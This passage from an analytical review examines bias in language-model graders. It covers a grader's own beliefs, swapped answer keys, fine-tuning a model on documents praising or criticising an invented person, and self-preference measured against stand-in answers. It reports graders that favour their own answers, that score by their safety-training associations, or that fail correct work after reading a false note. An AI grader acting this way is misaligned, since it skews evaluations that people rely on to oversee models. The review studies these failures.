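But accuracy can't explain all the scores, because some differ in ways that no fact about the world justifies. Gemma 2 9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1. Its stated reason was that the second sentence perpetuates racism. GPT-4o-mini refused to compare the morality of atheists and Jews when asked directly, but it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5, "Muslims are moral" a 3 and "Jews are moral" a 2.

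Zahraei and colleagues attribute such results to unbalanced safety data. One widely used collection, WildGuardMix, has 157 examples that teach a model to refuse claims of white superiority and none for claims of Black superiority. The property example also fits the stance view poorly, because Gemma would presumably agree that white people may own property. Its low score seems to reflect wording that its training associated with racism more than disagreement with the claim.

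### A person who does not exist

To answer the objection from accuracy properly, Zahraei and colleagues needed a belief that could be neither true nor false, so they invented a man called Dr Soriel Anvik. They trained the small open model OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and, separately, on 836 documents criticising him. They then compared its ratings of texts about him before and after the training.

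After the training on praise, the score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the training on criticism, the score for "Soriel Anvik is selfish" rose from 1 to 7, and the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1. Only the grader changed, not the sentences or their authors. Since there are no facts about Anvik, the grader can't have become better informed about him.

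The average changes were much smaller than in these examples. Praise raised scores for the bare positive claims by about 1.2 points and lowered scores for the strong negative arguments by about 1.1. Criticism raised scores for the bare negative claims by 1.3 points and lowered scores for the positive ones by 1.7. The averages are a better guide than single scores, which were erratic even before the training. The untrained model gave "Soriel Anvik is honest" a 1 and "Soriel Anvik is educated" a 7, although it had no information about him.

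A defender of the accuracy explanation could reply that the trained model was still using its evidence, since it had been trained on a thousand documents that all supported the same position. That is true, and models acquire their true beliefs in the same way. But a defender who says this accepts the claim that the stance view depends on, that the score reflects whatever the grader learned in training and is accurate only where the training was.

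The experiment has other weaknesses. Zahraei and colleagues call the effect symmetric, but they used different training methods for the praise and the criticism. For the praise they adjusted a small set of added weights over 40 passes through the documents, and for the criticism they retrained the whole model over 500 passes, so the two results are comparable in direction but not in size. Both methods involve far more repetition than a real model would normally get on one topic. Training also increased belief and familiarity together. Training on a thousand documents praising Anvik makes praise of him both credible and highly predictable to the model, and a grader that simply favoured predictable text would have changed its scores in the same direction.

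### Answer keys that contradict the grader

Another way to avoid the objection is to define the correct verdict independently of the truth. Many benchmarks give the grader a reference answer, and the grader judges only whether a model's answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answer with a wrong one and checked whether 13 graders still followed it.

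One of their questions concerns the best goalkeeper, and the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. In a plausible swap the reference becomes Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. In a random swap it becomes Joyce John II, a name from elsewhere in the same dataset that belongs to nobody in football. The researchers also prepared two full-sentence answers, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement. Each answer is correct under one reference and incorrect under the other, whoever the best goalkeeper may be. They kept only replacements that all 13 graders considered wrong, and calculated:

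gap = (accuracy with the original reference) − (accuracy with the swapped reference)

The same two answers appear under both references, so neither authorship nor writing quality can produce a gap. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps had these effects:

| Grader | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
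| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A grader that ignored the swapped reference and went entirely by its own belief would score zero. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to the 50% it would get by marking every answer incorrect. That fits the breakdown by Lee and colleagues, who found the steepest losses where the answer matched the swapped reference but the grader rejected it.

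Several comparisons link the failures to the strength of the grader's belief. Science facts, which models know well, produced larger gaps than PopQA, a set of mostly "who" questions. Gaps were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and larger when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one. Random replacements impaired grading more than plausible ones.

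In a further test, Lee and colleagues took questions on which the grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the grader's answer as the replacement reference. The gap nearly disappeared, which they took as proof that graders follow a reference they agree with. This is a little odd, because if belief decided the verdicts, the graders should now have done worse under the original reference, which contradicted their own answers. They likely didn't because models hold weaker beliefs on questions they get wrong.

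The accuracy objection has some merit here too, because a grader that rejects Joyce John II is right about football. But the grader's task was to compare two texts, and a reference can contradict a grader for good reasons, such as when the facts have changed since the grader's training.

The newer graders did much better. Lee and colleagues stress that larger models were no safer, and within some families the larger model had the bigger gap. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The thinking version of Qwen 3 30B, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering, lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. This training seems to help, although just asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its gap on the same questions.

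Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, are more pessimistic about strong models, on thinner evidence. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between two humans and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans. In one disputed case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was yes. GPT-4o rejected an answer that repeated the passage faithfully, because the advice was wrong and dangerous. That verdict may come partly from training against harmful advice rather than from a belief about treating toothache.

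Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 only on answering questions, not on grading. Its accuracy when told to rely on a passage alone was about 31 points lower for implausible passages that contradicted its beliefs than for passages that agreed with them. Its accuracy when told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one. They infer that graders' bias towards their own beliefs may grow as models improve. But the second result suggests the opposite, since GPT-5.2 gave up its own belief when told to use it. GPT-5's grading also hardly changed in the direct test by Lee and colleagues.

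### Questions with no agreed answer

Strategy memos and policy essays rarely come with a reference answer, and people disagree about many of the questions they address. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, open scientific problems and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had data on human answers, they generally kept questions on which no answer had won more than 70% of the votes.

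Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions, with an explicit option to stay neutral. Each model then wrote a case of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy of the same model graded the two cases, again with the option of a tie. Because the grader's own model wrote both cases, any effect of grading its own text applies equally to both and cancels out.

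The models were often neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but all five took sides much more often when they compared the two cases as graders. GPT-4o and the others sided, for example, with watching sport on television for its convenience, with vegetarianism for health and the environment, and with "no" on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. On the questions with known human answers, the graders with the most consistent preferences matched the spread of human opinion worst. A model's neutral answer is a poor guide to how it will grade, so the company in the memo example could not rule out a standing preference for entry by asking the model for its opinion.

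The evidence that the graders were following a prior position is indirect, because Radharapu and colleagues mainly counted ties. A grader may also pick a side because that side is easier to argue well. When the graders scored the case for each side separately, they were less one-sided on some kinds of question and often gave equal scores to two well-argued cases. Radharapu and colleagues think this happened because the graders attended to reasoning and presentation, which we would not expect if graders favoured positions they already held.

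A preliminary test with GPT-4o is also in some tension with the findings on bare claims. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the written cases with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores. The criteria may explain the difference, since these graders scored helpfulness and depth. Or a bare claim may earn points for agreement only when the model treats the matter as settled.

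Radharapu and colleagues also staged debates between models and found that a judge model declared about as many ties whichever models were debating. They take this as a sign that the judge's stance is its own. But a steady rate of ties does not show that the same side kept winning; that requires counting each side's wins.

### Arguments against a model's own belief

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 subjective questions to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), five times each and in reworded form, and dropped every question on which any model wavered. Fewer than half the questions (145) remained, because models have no stable position on many disputed matters.

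The four models then debated each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates under instructions to be objective. On a given question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, although the debaters varied. When a single model argued for one side and the judge questioned it, the figure was 78%. A judge that flipped a coin would score between 58% and 64% on this kind of measure, because one side always ends up ahead by chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs, and a side with better reasons available would also keep winning.

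The debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they held. Carro and colleagues see this as evidence that it is hard to lie convincingly. The stance agreement effect could also explain this. Language models often share opinions, as Romasanta and colleagues found when they questioned models about business strategy, so a debater that argues for its own belief is often arguing for the judge's too.

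Another part of the study seems to count against the stance view. Carro and colleagues took arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, and asked which was better. GPT-5-chat was the only rater, and it was not told who had written the arguments or what the writers believed. For all four debaters, it rated the arguments against the debater's belief higher for relevance and clarity, and those arguments also tended to contain more evidence.

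GPT-5-chat preferred arguments that went against the debater's beliefs, but the stance view concerns the grader's beliefs. The result would count against the view if GPT-5-chat agreed with the debaters, because it would then have preferred arguments for positions it rejected. It probably did agree with them on the easier moral questions, where most models give the same answer, so the result is mild evidence that a grader can rate clarity and relevance without favouring its own side. The evidence is only mild because nobody measured GPT-5-chat's beliefs or held the quality of the arguments constant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's belief may take more effort and produce a more elaborate argument, so GPT-5-chat may simply have picked the better text.

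### Newer graders

Most of the graders in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newest in Zahraei and colleagues' comparison of gaps is DeepSeek v3.2, from late 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the one-word test on the leading models of 2026. GPT-5's results with swapped references give some reason to expect smaller effects, at least where the instructions are precise and the answer is a name or a fact. They are little evidence about essays and strategy memos, where the grader has to decide for itself what counts as good.

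Some graders can now use tools to check work, but they can still reach the wrong verdict after finding the right evidence. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It still failed the work, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99, because a false note attributed to an expert had described the work as faulty. The grader took that belief from its prompt and not from its training, so the example concerns deference to authority. But the error resembles that of the models that noticed a claim had no support and scored it highly anyway.

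Two other studies tested their own graders for bias and found little. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude to score pairs of answers about international conflicts for unequal treatment of countries, and hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 each labelled the position a model had taken in 300 conversations. Any two graders disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where the position was borderline, and no grader leaned consistently one way. In both studies, though, the graders' task was to identify a slant or a position, and a grader can label an argument's position correctly and still give the argument a lower score because it disagrees with that position.

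## The view that most measured self-preference is grader error

The last two views explain why a grader might favour its own answers. A third view is that studies overstate this favouritism, because much of what they measure comes from the other two possibilities in the memo example, better answers and guessing.

### When the grader's own answer is better

Strong models write better answers than weak ones, so a strong model that grades fairly will often choose its own answers. To see how often, Chen and colleagues had 11 graders from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 factual questions and a set of programming exercises. Graders that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, and they chose their own answers more often.

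Some of these choices are correct. On questions where exactly one of the two answers is right, the warranted share is:

warranted share = (own right answer chosen) ÷ (own answer chosen)

The harmful self-preference rate defined earlier has a different denominator, the number of cases in which the grader's own answer is the wrong one, so both figures can be high at once. Suppose a grader is right and its rival wrong on 95 questions, and the grader is wrong and its rival right on 5. If the grader picks its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the 5, its warranted share is 95 ÷ 99, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

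Qwen 2.5 72B comes close to this example. On mathematics, its warranted share was 97.3% and its harmful rate was 86.2%. Across the 11 graders, the harmful rate on mathematics and factual questions tended to rise with ability, so Chen and colleagues warn that strong models seldom err but tend to prefer their own answers when they do. The 86.2% calls for some caution because it averages the rates against seven rivals, all weighted equally. The rate was 100% against five of them, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A strong grader is rarely wrong where a weak rival is right, so the 100% figures probably come from only a few questions. Llama 3.3 70B, another strong grader, had a harmful rate of only 34.3% on mathematics.

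Open-ended questions have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models instead: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. (Zhi-Yuan Chen led this team, and Wei-Lin Chen led the one above.) Their measure is a difference between two win rates:

bias score = (win rate the grader gives its own answers) − (win rate the panel gives them)

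The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% and the panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen appears to favour itself slightly when compared with Llama, but marked itself down when compared with the panel. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with humans 74% of the time on the 100 pairs that they also judged.

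Chen, Wang and colleagues found much less bias in larger graders. Qwen 2.5 0.5B had a bias score of 41.7 points, while the 14B version had 2.1. But random guessing could produce the smaller model's score. A grader that guesses picks its own answers 50% of the time, and if they deserve to win only 8% of the time, its bias score is 42. Roytburg and colleagues later analysed the same data and found that the smaller model gave its own losing answers an average probability of 49.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

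In a further experiment, DeepSeek V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and was removed from the panel so that it would not judge its own rewriting. The attractive style lowered the bias score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. The humorous style lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 8.4 to 5.9. Style therefore seems to account for part of the bias, and Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that content may account for some of the rest. However, a strong model may also improve a weak answer as it rewrites it. The two answers would then be closer in quality, and a guessing grader's bias score would shrink even if style had no effect on its choices.

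Training two models on the same data also reduced the bias. After training on the same 200,000 conversations, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had bias scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions their developers had trained separately. Shared training makes two models write and judge more alike, so this result does not show which of these changes reduced the bias.

### Answers of equal quality

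Another way to deal with quality is to use only pairs in which neither answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 everyday questions from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written none of the answers, scored each from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order changed:

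bias = (share of equal pairs in which the grader picks its own answer twice) − (share of equal pairs by other models in which it picks a pre-set answer twice)

Eight graders favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer twice in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

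Yang and colleagues gave each of these graders 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and seven graders chose the better answer less than 80% of the time. Two of the seven, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did little better than chance. When two answers were equally good, they also picked their own in both orders less than 1% of the time. Their negative scores probably came more from verdicts that depended on the order of the answers than from a preference for other models' text. Of the 13 graders that reached 80%, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were neutral.

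This split does not fit well with any theory that graders generally favour their own text. It also shows that guessing does not fully explain the results, since a capable grader that guessed on equal pairs would score zero. But the design does not isolate the effect of authorship. The baseline allows either answer in a pair to be the pre-set one, so it equals half the share of verdicts that stay the same in both orders, whatever kind of answer the grader likes. It therefore corrects for order but not for general taste, and a grader that both likes and writes long answers would appear to favour itself. The pairs were also only roughly equal, because GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer.

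The results by task type are less reliable than the overall results. Yang and colleagues report two sets of results by task type that disagree with each other. In both sets, Qwen3 235B Thinking's bias on every task type is much too high to be consistent with its overall bias of 0.124.

### When the question is too hard for the grader

A model that gets a question wrong is likely to grade other answers to that question badly as well. To show how this inflates self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues split the measured bias into two parts. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the grader's own answer is better by an outside standard. When it is better, the grader picks it with average probability *w*, and when it is worse, with average probability *h*. The grader therefore picks its own answer with an average probability of *aw* + (1 − *a*)*h*, whereas a perfect grader would pick it with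 probability *a*. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

bias = (1 − *a*)*h* − *a*(1 − *w*)

The first term is unearned credit for the grader's own worse answers, and the second is unrecognised merit in its better ones. A grader that guesses at random has *h* = *w* = 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − *a*, even though authorship doesn't affect its verdicts. It seems to favour itself by 40 percentage points if its answers are better on 10% of questions, and to disfavour itself by the same amount if they are better on 90%.

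Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on *h*, a version of the harmful self-preference rate that uses probabilities instead of final verdicts. Guessing raises this rate too, so they used stand-in answers as a baseline. If the grader's answer had lost to a rival's by the outside standard, they took an answer from a third model that had also lost to the rival's, and asked the grader to compare the two:

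excess = P(grader picks its own worse answer over the rival's) − P(grader picks the stand-in over the rival's)

Suppose a grader picks its own wrong answer with probability 0.40 and a stand-in with probability 0.37. Harmful self-preference would be 40% by the usual measure, but only 3 percentage points of that are due to the answer being the grader's own. When several stand-ins were available, the researchers averaged over them.

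They applied this to 37,448 pairs, using data from four earlier studies: the two by the Chen teams, the summary study by Panickssery and colleagues, and the reading-comprehension study by Mahbub and Feng. By their count, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The averages below are in percentage points and come from their results for individual graders. An excess counts as "clear" if it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

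| Task | Results | Average probability of picking own worse answer | Average excess over stand-ins | Results with a clear excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Factual questions | 11 | 49.1 | 6.9 | 7 |
| Programming | 11 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 7 |
| Following instructions | 8 | 38.4 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 32.9 | −2.5 | 1 |
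| News summaries | 4 | 48.3 | −20.7 | 0 |

Most of the apparent self-preference disappears on every task, but 28 of the 54 results still show a clear excess, and some of these are large. On mathematics, 20 of Qwen 2.5 72B's 54 points remained, and on following instructions, 23 of Gemma 2 9B's 44 points remained. The order of the graders also changed. On programming, Qwen 2.5 72B had one of the lowest raw rates but the largest excess, so a developer who chose a grader by its raw rate could have picked the one that most favored its own answers.

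The 10.4% is what remains after subtracting 89.6%, a figure the paper describes in two ways. In the abstract, 89.6% is the share of self-preference covered by the results that stayed significant, but in the introduction and conclusion it is the share that grader error explains. The individual results support the second reading. The plain average of their percentage reductions is 89.6% without the four results for news summaries and 93.5% with them. This average gives every result equal weight and lets graders that preferred the stand-ins offset those that preferred themselves, so the 10.4% does not mean that authorship affected a tenth of the verdicts or that each grader kept a tenth of its bias.

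Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether graders were as unsure about stand-ins as about their own answers. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 when a grader gives both options a probability of 0.5 and 0 when it is certain. Entropy on a grader's own worse answers correlated strongly with entropy on stand-ins, at 0.85. This fits the idea that hard questions cause the uncertainty, but the test would not reveal a small bias, because a grader that picked its own answer with probability 0.6 would still have an entropy of 0.97.

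### Whether the stand-ins are good enough

The method depends on the stand-in being about as bad as the answer it replaces. Matching ensures only that both lost to the same rival, so one could have lost narrowly and the other badly. To support the matching, Roytburg and colleagues report that graders' overall win rates correlated at 0.85 with those of their stand-ins, and that leaving out stand-ins from the grader's own family made little difference.

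The evidence is weakest for the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the stand-ins to their own summaries by 18 to 23 points. If graders neither favoured nor disfavoured their own text, the gap would be about zero, so a gap of about 20 points towards the stand-ins suggests that the stand-ins differed from the originals in some way the graders liked. The stand-ins for GPT-4 came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, which may have written better summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, without human labels for most of them. The result undermines the earlier estimates of self-preference on these summaries, which are the best-known evidence for the recognition view, but it does not establish that GPT-4 disfavours its own text.

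On other tasks, the stand-in's mistake may differ from the grader's. If a grader believes the answer is B when it is C, a stand-in that says D is equally wrong, but the grader has no reason to agree with it. Any excess could then come from authorship or from the grader agreeing with its own answer. This may be why the largest average excess is on truthfulness, where the questions test whether models repeat common falsehoods and a model's wrong answer is likely to state something it believes.

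### The same wrong answer from another author

In an appendix, Roytburg and colleagues address this problem for mathematics, programming and factual questions by keeping only stand-ins with the same wrong final answer as the grader's own. In the example, the grader's answer and the stand-in are now both B, and the rival's is C. Position is the same and both answers are wrong, so what remains should be close to the own-text effect. The table gives the excess in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

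| Grader | Excess over stand-ins with the same wrong answer | Excess over all stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 (2.3) | 4.4 (1.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 11.8 (2.4) | 11.6 (1.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9 (2.5) | 12.8 (1.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.1 (2.5) | 0.1 (1.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.9 (2.1) | −5.6 (1.5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 (1.9) | 0.8 (1.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −3.5 (2.3) | −2.7 (1.4) |
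| Gemma 2 27B | −4.1 (2.7) | −6.8 (1.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −4.8 (2.1) | −5.2 (1.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −5.4 (2.8) | 0.5 (1.9) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −9.1 (2.4) | −9.6 (1.6) |

Three of the 11 graders clearly preferred their own version of the mistake, by 8 to 14 points. Agreement with the final answer cannot explain this, because both versions gave the same answer. The other eight graders' preferences were at or below zero, and most were within two standard errors of it. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest effect, while Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size from the same developer, had none.

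The test does not show whether the three graders recognised their own version or only found its phrasing familiar. The worked solutions also differed even where the final answers matched, so a grader that reached B by certain steps may find a solution that uses the same steps more convincing. This would be agreement with the argument's steps rather than a preference for the text. It is unclear what counts as the same wrong answer for programs, since two faulty programs rarely fail in exactly the same way.

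The test also doesn't measure the stance agreement effect, although the two columns give a hint about it. A grader's own answer can benefit from both authorship and agreement with all stand-ins, but only from authorship with the same wrong answer. If agreement mattered much on these tasks, the column for all stand-ins should be higher, but both columns average almost exactly zero. Qwen 2.5 72B lost 5 points when position was fixed, as the stance view would predict, but Llama 3.3 70B gained 9. The comparison is rough because the two columns cover different questions. Mistakes that several models share are probably the tempting ones, and a grader may treat those differently.

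There are two further reasons for caution. First, a third version of the test took stand-ins only from the two models closest to the grader in overall accuracy, regardless of their final answers. In that version, the excess fell to 2.1 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.9 for Qwen 2.5 32B, both within the margin of error, but stayed at 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Second, the appendix is inconsistent with the main results. For nine of the 11 graders, its figure for all stand-ins is lower than the average of the grader's three main results. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the appendix figure is 0.5 points and the average is 8.8. Roytburg and colleagues do not explain the gap. If its cause also lowered the first column, some of the eight graders at or below zero may have a small own-text effect after all.

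### Graders that write out their reasoning

If grader error causes most of the measured self-preference, helping the grader reason should reduce it. Chen and colleagues asked five graders to reason step by step before giving a verdict (chain-of-thought prompting). Harmful self-preference fell for all five on mathematics and factual questions, but by very different amounts. Qwen 2.5 7B dropped from 56.9% to 19.3% on mathematics, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped only from 73.4% to 68.5% on factual questions. Models trained to reason at length mostly had even lower rates, but they had written their own answers, so the answers they misjudged were different.

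Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with stand-ins. The table shows each grader's excess in percentage points, first with an immediate verdict and then with written reasoning.

| Grader | Mathematics | Factual questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
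| Qwen 2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

They call the benefit of written reasoning inconsistent and write that self-preference rose on factual questions. The raw rates did rise on those questions for four of the five graders. But the excess over stand-ins fell for all five there, and in 11 of the 15 comparisons overall, so the evidence for written reasoning is stronger than their discussion suggests.

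Mathematics is the exception, and the rise for Qwen 2.5 14B is large. A grader that works through a problem may repeat its original mistake, arrive at the same wrong answer and then approve the solution that matches. If so, reasoning would reduce guessing but strengthen the grader's agreement with its own position. The test does not show whether this happens, because its stand-ins could give any wrong answer.

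Yang and colleagues also found that written reasoning sometimes slightly increased self-preference on pairs of equal quality. They had more success with a prompt that made the grader choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average for four graders with strong self-preference.

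### Complaint handling, where graders still favour themselves

The results of a recent customer service study are harder to explain as grader error. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), seven models dealt with complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery firms. Four of the seven also graded the conversations, scoring them from 1 to 5 on how fairly the agent had treated the customer, how fair the process was and how fair the outcome was.

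Because some graders are stricter than others, Ng and colleagues first put all the scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from each grader's own average. They then compared each grader with the other three:

advantage = (grader's score on the common scale) − (average of the other three graders' scores)

All four graders gave their largest advantage to their own model. The advantage was 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3 32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5, all statistically significant. It did not extend to every model from the same developer, since GPT-5 marked GPT-4o mini down by 0.12. Differences in answer quality cancel out, as in the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, and random guessing would not favour any particular model.

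Differences in grading skill could produce part of the pattern, though. A grader that separates good work from bad more sharply than its peers will give the best agents an advantage, and one that separates them less sharply will do the opposite. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two best agents, gave each other almost as large an advantage as they gave themselves, while Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker agents, marked both of them down by about 0.2. But skill doesn't explain all of the advantage Llama gave itself, because it gave GPT-4o mini, the weakest agent, only 0.06. Qwen3 32B also gave itself far more than it gave any other agent. Llama and Qwen are therefore better evidence that grader error doesn't explain all of the measured self-preference.

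The effect was too small to change which model ranked first. All four graders ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek V4 Pro second, so three of the four placed another model above their own. Like the medical rankings, this comparison cannot separate a grader's preference for its own text from a preference for any agent that handles complaints as the grader would.

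## Experiments that separate who wrote an answer from what it says

Llama 3.3 70B may have favoured its own customer service conversations because it wrote them or because of how they settled complaints. Author and position usually go together, so a researcher would have to vary them separately to tell which reason applies.

### Four memos

In the memo example, this takes two more memos, one by the grader's model arguing against entering the market and one by the rival arguing for it. Suppose the four memos are equally good, and the grader, which favours entry, scores each out of 10. The scores below are invented.

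| Author | For entry (grader agrees) | Against entry (grader disagrees) |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's model | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| The rival | 7.4 | 5.9 |

Comparing the rows gives the own-text effect, and comparing the columns gives the stance agreement effect:

own-text effect = ½ × [(8.0 − 7.4) + (6.3 − 5.9)] = 0.5

stance agreement effect = ½ × [(8.0 − 6.3) + (7.4 − 5.9)] = 1.6

An ordinary evaluation compares only 8.0 with 5.9 and reports 2.1 points of "self-preference", but 1.6 of those points come from agreement. The two effects add up to this gap whatever the four scores are.

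Of the other two memos, the grader scores the rival's memo for entry at 7.4 and its own memo against entry at 6.3. Anyone who saw only that pair would instead conclude that the grader disfavours its own writing by 1.1 points, which is the difference between the two effects.

The averages can also hide whether the effect of authorship depends on agreement. Here authorship adds 0.6 points when the grader agrees with the memo and 0.4 when it disagrees. If the figures were 1.0 and 0, the average would still be 0.5, but the grader would favour its own writing only when it agreed with the memo. A study should therefore report all four scores.

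Holding quality fixed is the hard part. A model told to argue against its own view may write a weaker memo, and then some of the 1.6 points would reflect the difference in quality. It may also write a stronger one, as the debaters studied by Carro and colleagues seem to have done. The company would need outside readers to match the memos for quality, ideally readers with no opinion on entry, because people also overrate arguments they agree with. It would also have to find out beforehand which side the grader takes, and repeat the test on many business questions to average out the noise.

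### Reading questions with one right answer

Mahbub and Feng varied both author and position, using a set of 2,086 multiple-choice questions called QuALITY. Each question has four options and concerns a story or magazine article of about 4,200 words. A model picked an option and wrote a short reason for it. The option is the answer's position, and the reason contains most of the style.

Five open models acted as graders: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each grader saw the passage, the question and two answers, with the answers shown in both orders. Mahbub and Feng dropped verdicts that changed with the order and kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

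DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers a win rate of 73%, compared with 66% under the answer key. The weaker graders underrated their own answers. The stronger graders lost the most accuracy when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 judged better than Llama 4 Scout overall but worse than both Llama 4 models in these cases.

The prompt asked the grader which answer was correct, so a grader that still believed its original option was correct was following instructions when it picked that option. Mahbub and Feng accept this, and conclude that nobody could remove self-preference completely without separating a grader's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. The two answers in a pair always chose different options, so a grader that stuck to its original choice would have given itself a win rate of 100%. DeepSeek-V3's rate was 73%, so it evidently switched options quite often when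 it saw the alternative.

Mahbub and Feng also asked the graders, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers they had written. On the harmful cases, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63. Mahbub and Feng took this as support for the recognition view and tried to reduce self-preference by making the grader's own answer harder to recognise.

### Two synonyms, then a full paraphrase

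The smallest change replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the graders, chose the words and avoided any that appeared in the question. The option and the argument stayed the same. Recognition fell, especially for the stronger graders, and so did harmful self-preference.

A clumsy synonym could also have made the answer worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng had the same graders judge edited answers that other models had written, and the edits changed those verdicts much less. They also hired 30 people, who made 2,500 comparisons of original and edited answers and found no difference in quality. These controls make the synonym test the study's best evidence for an own-text effect.

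These experiments are weaker evidence that graders prefer their own answers because they recognize them. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more graders. The table shows how often each grader identified its own answer, and how often it picked its own answer when that answer was wrong.

| Grader | Identified own answer, before → after | Picked own wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
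| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 73.2% → 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 71.2% → 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 71.7% → 68.6% |
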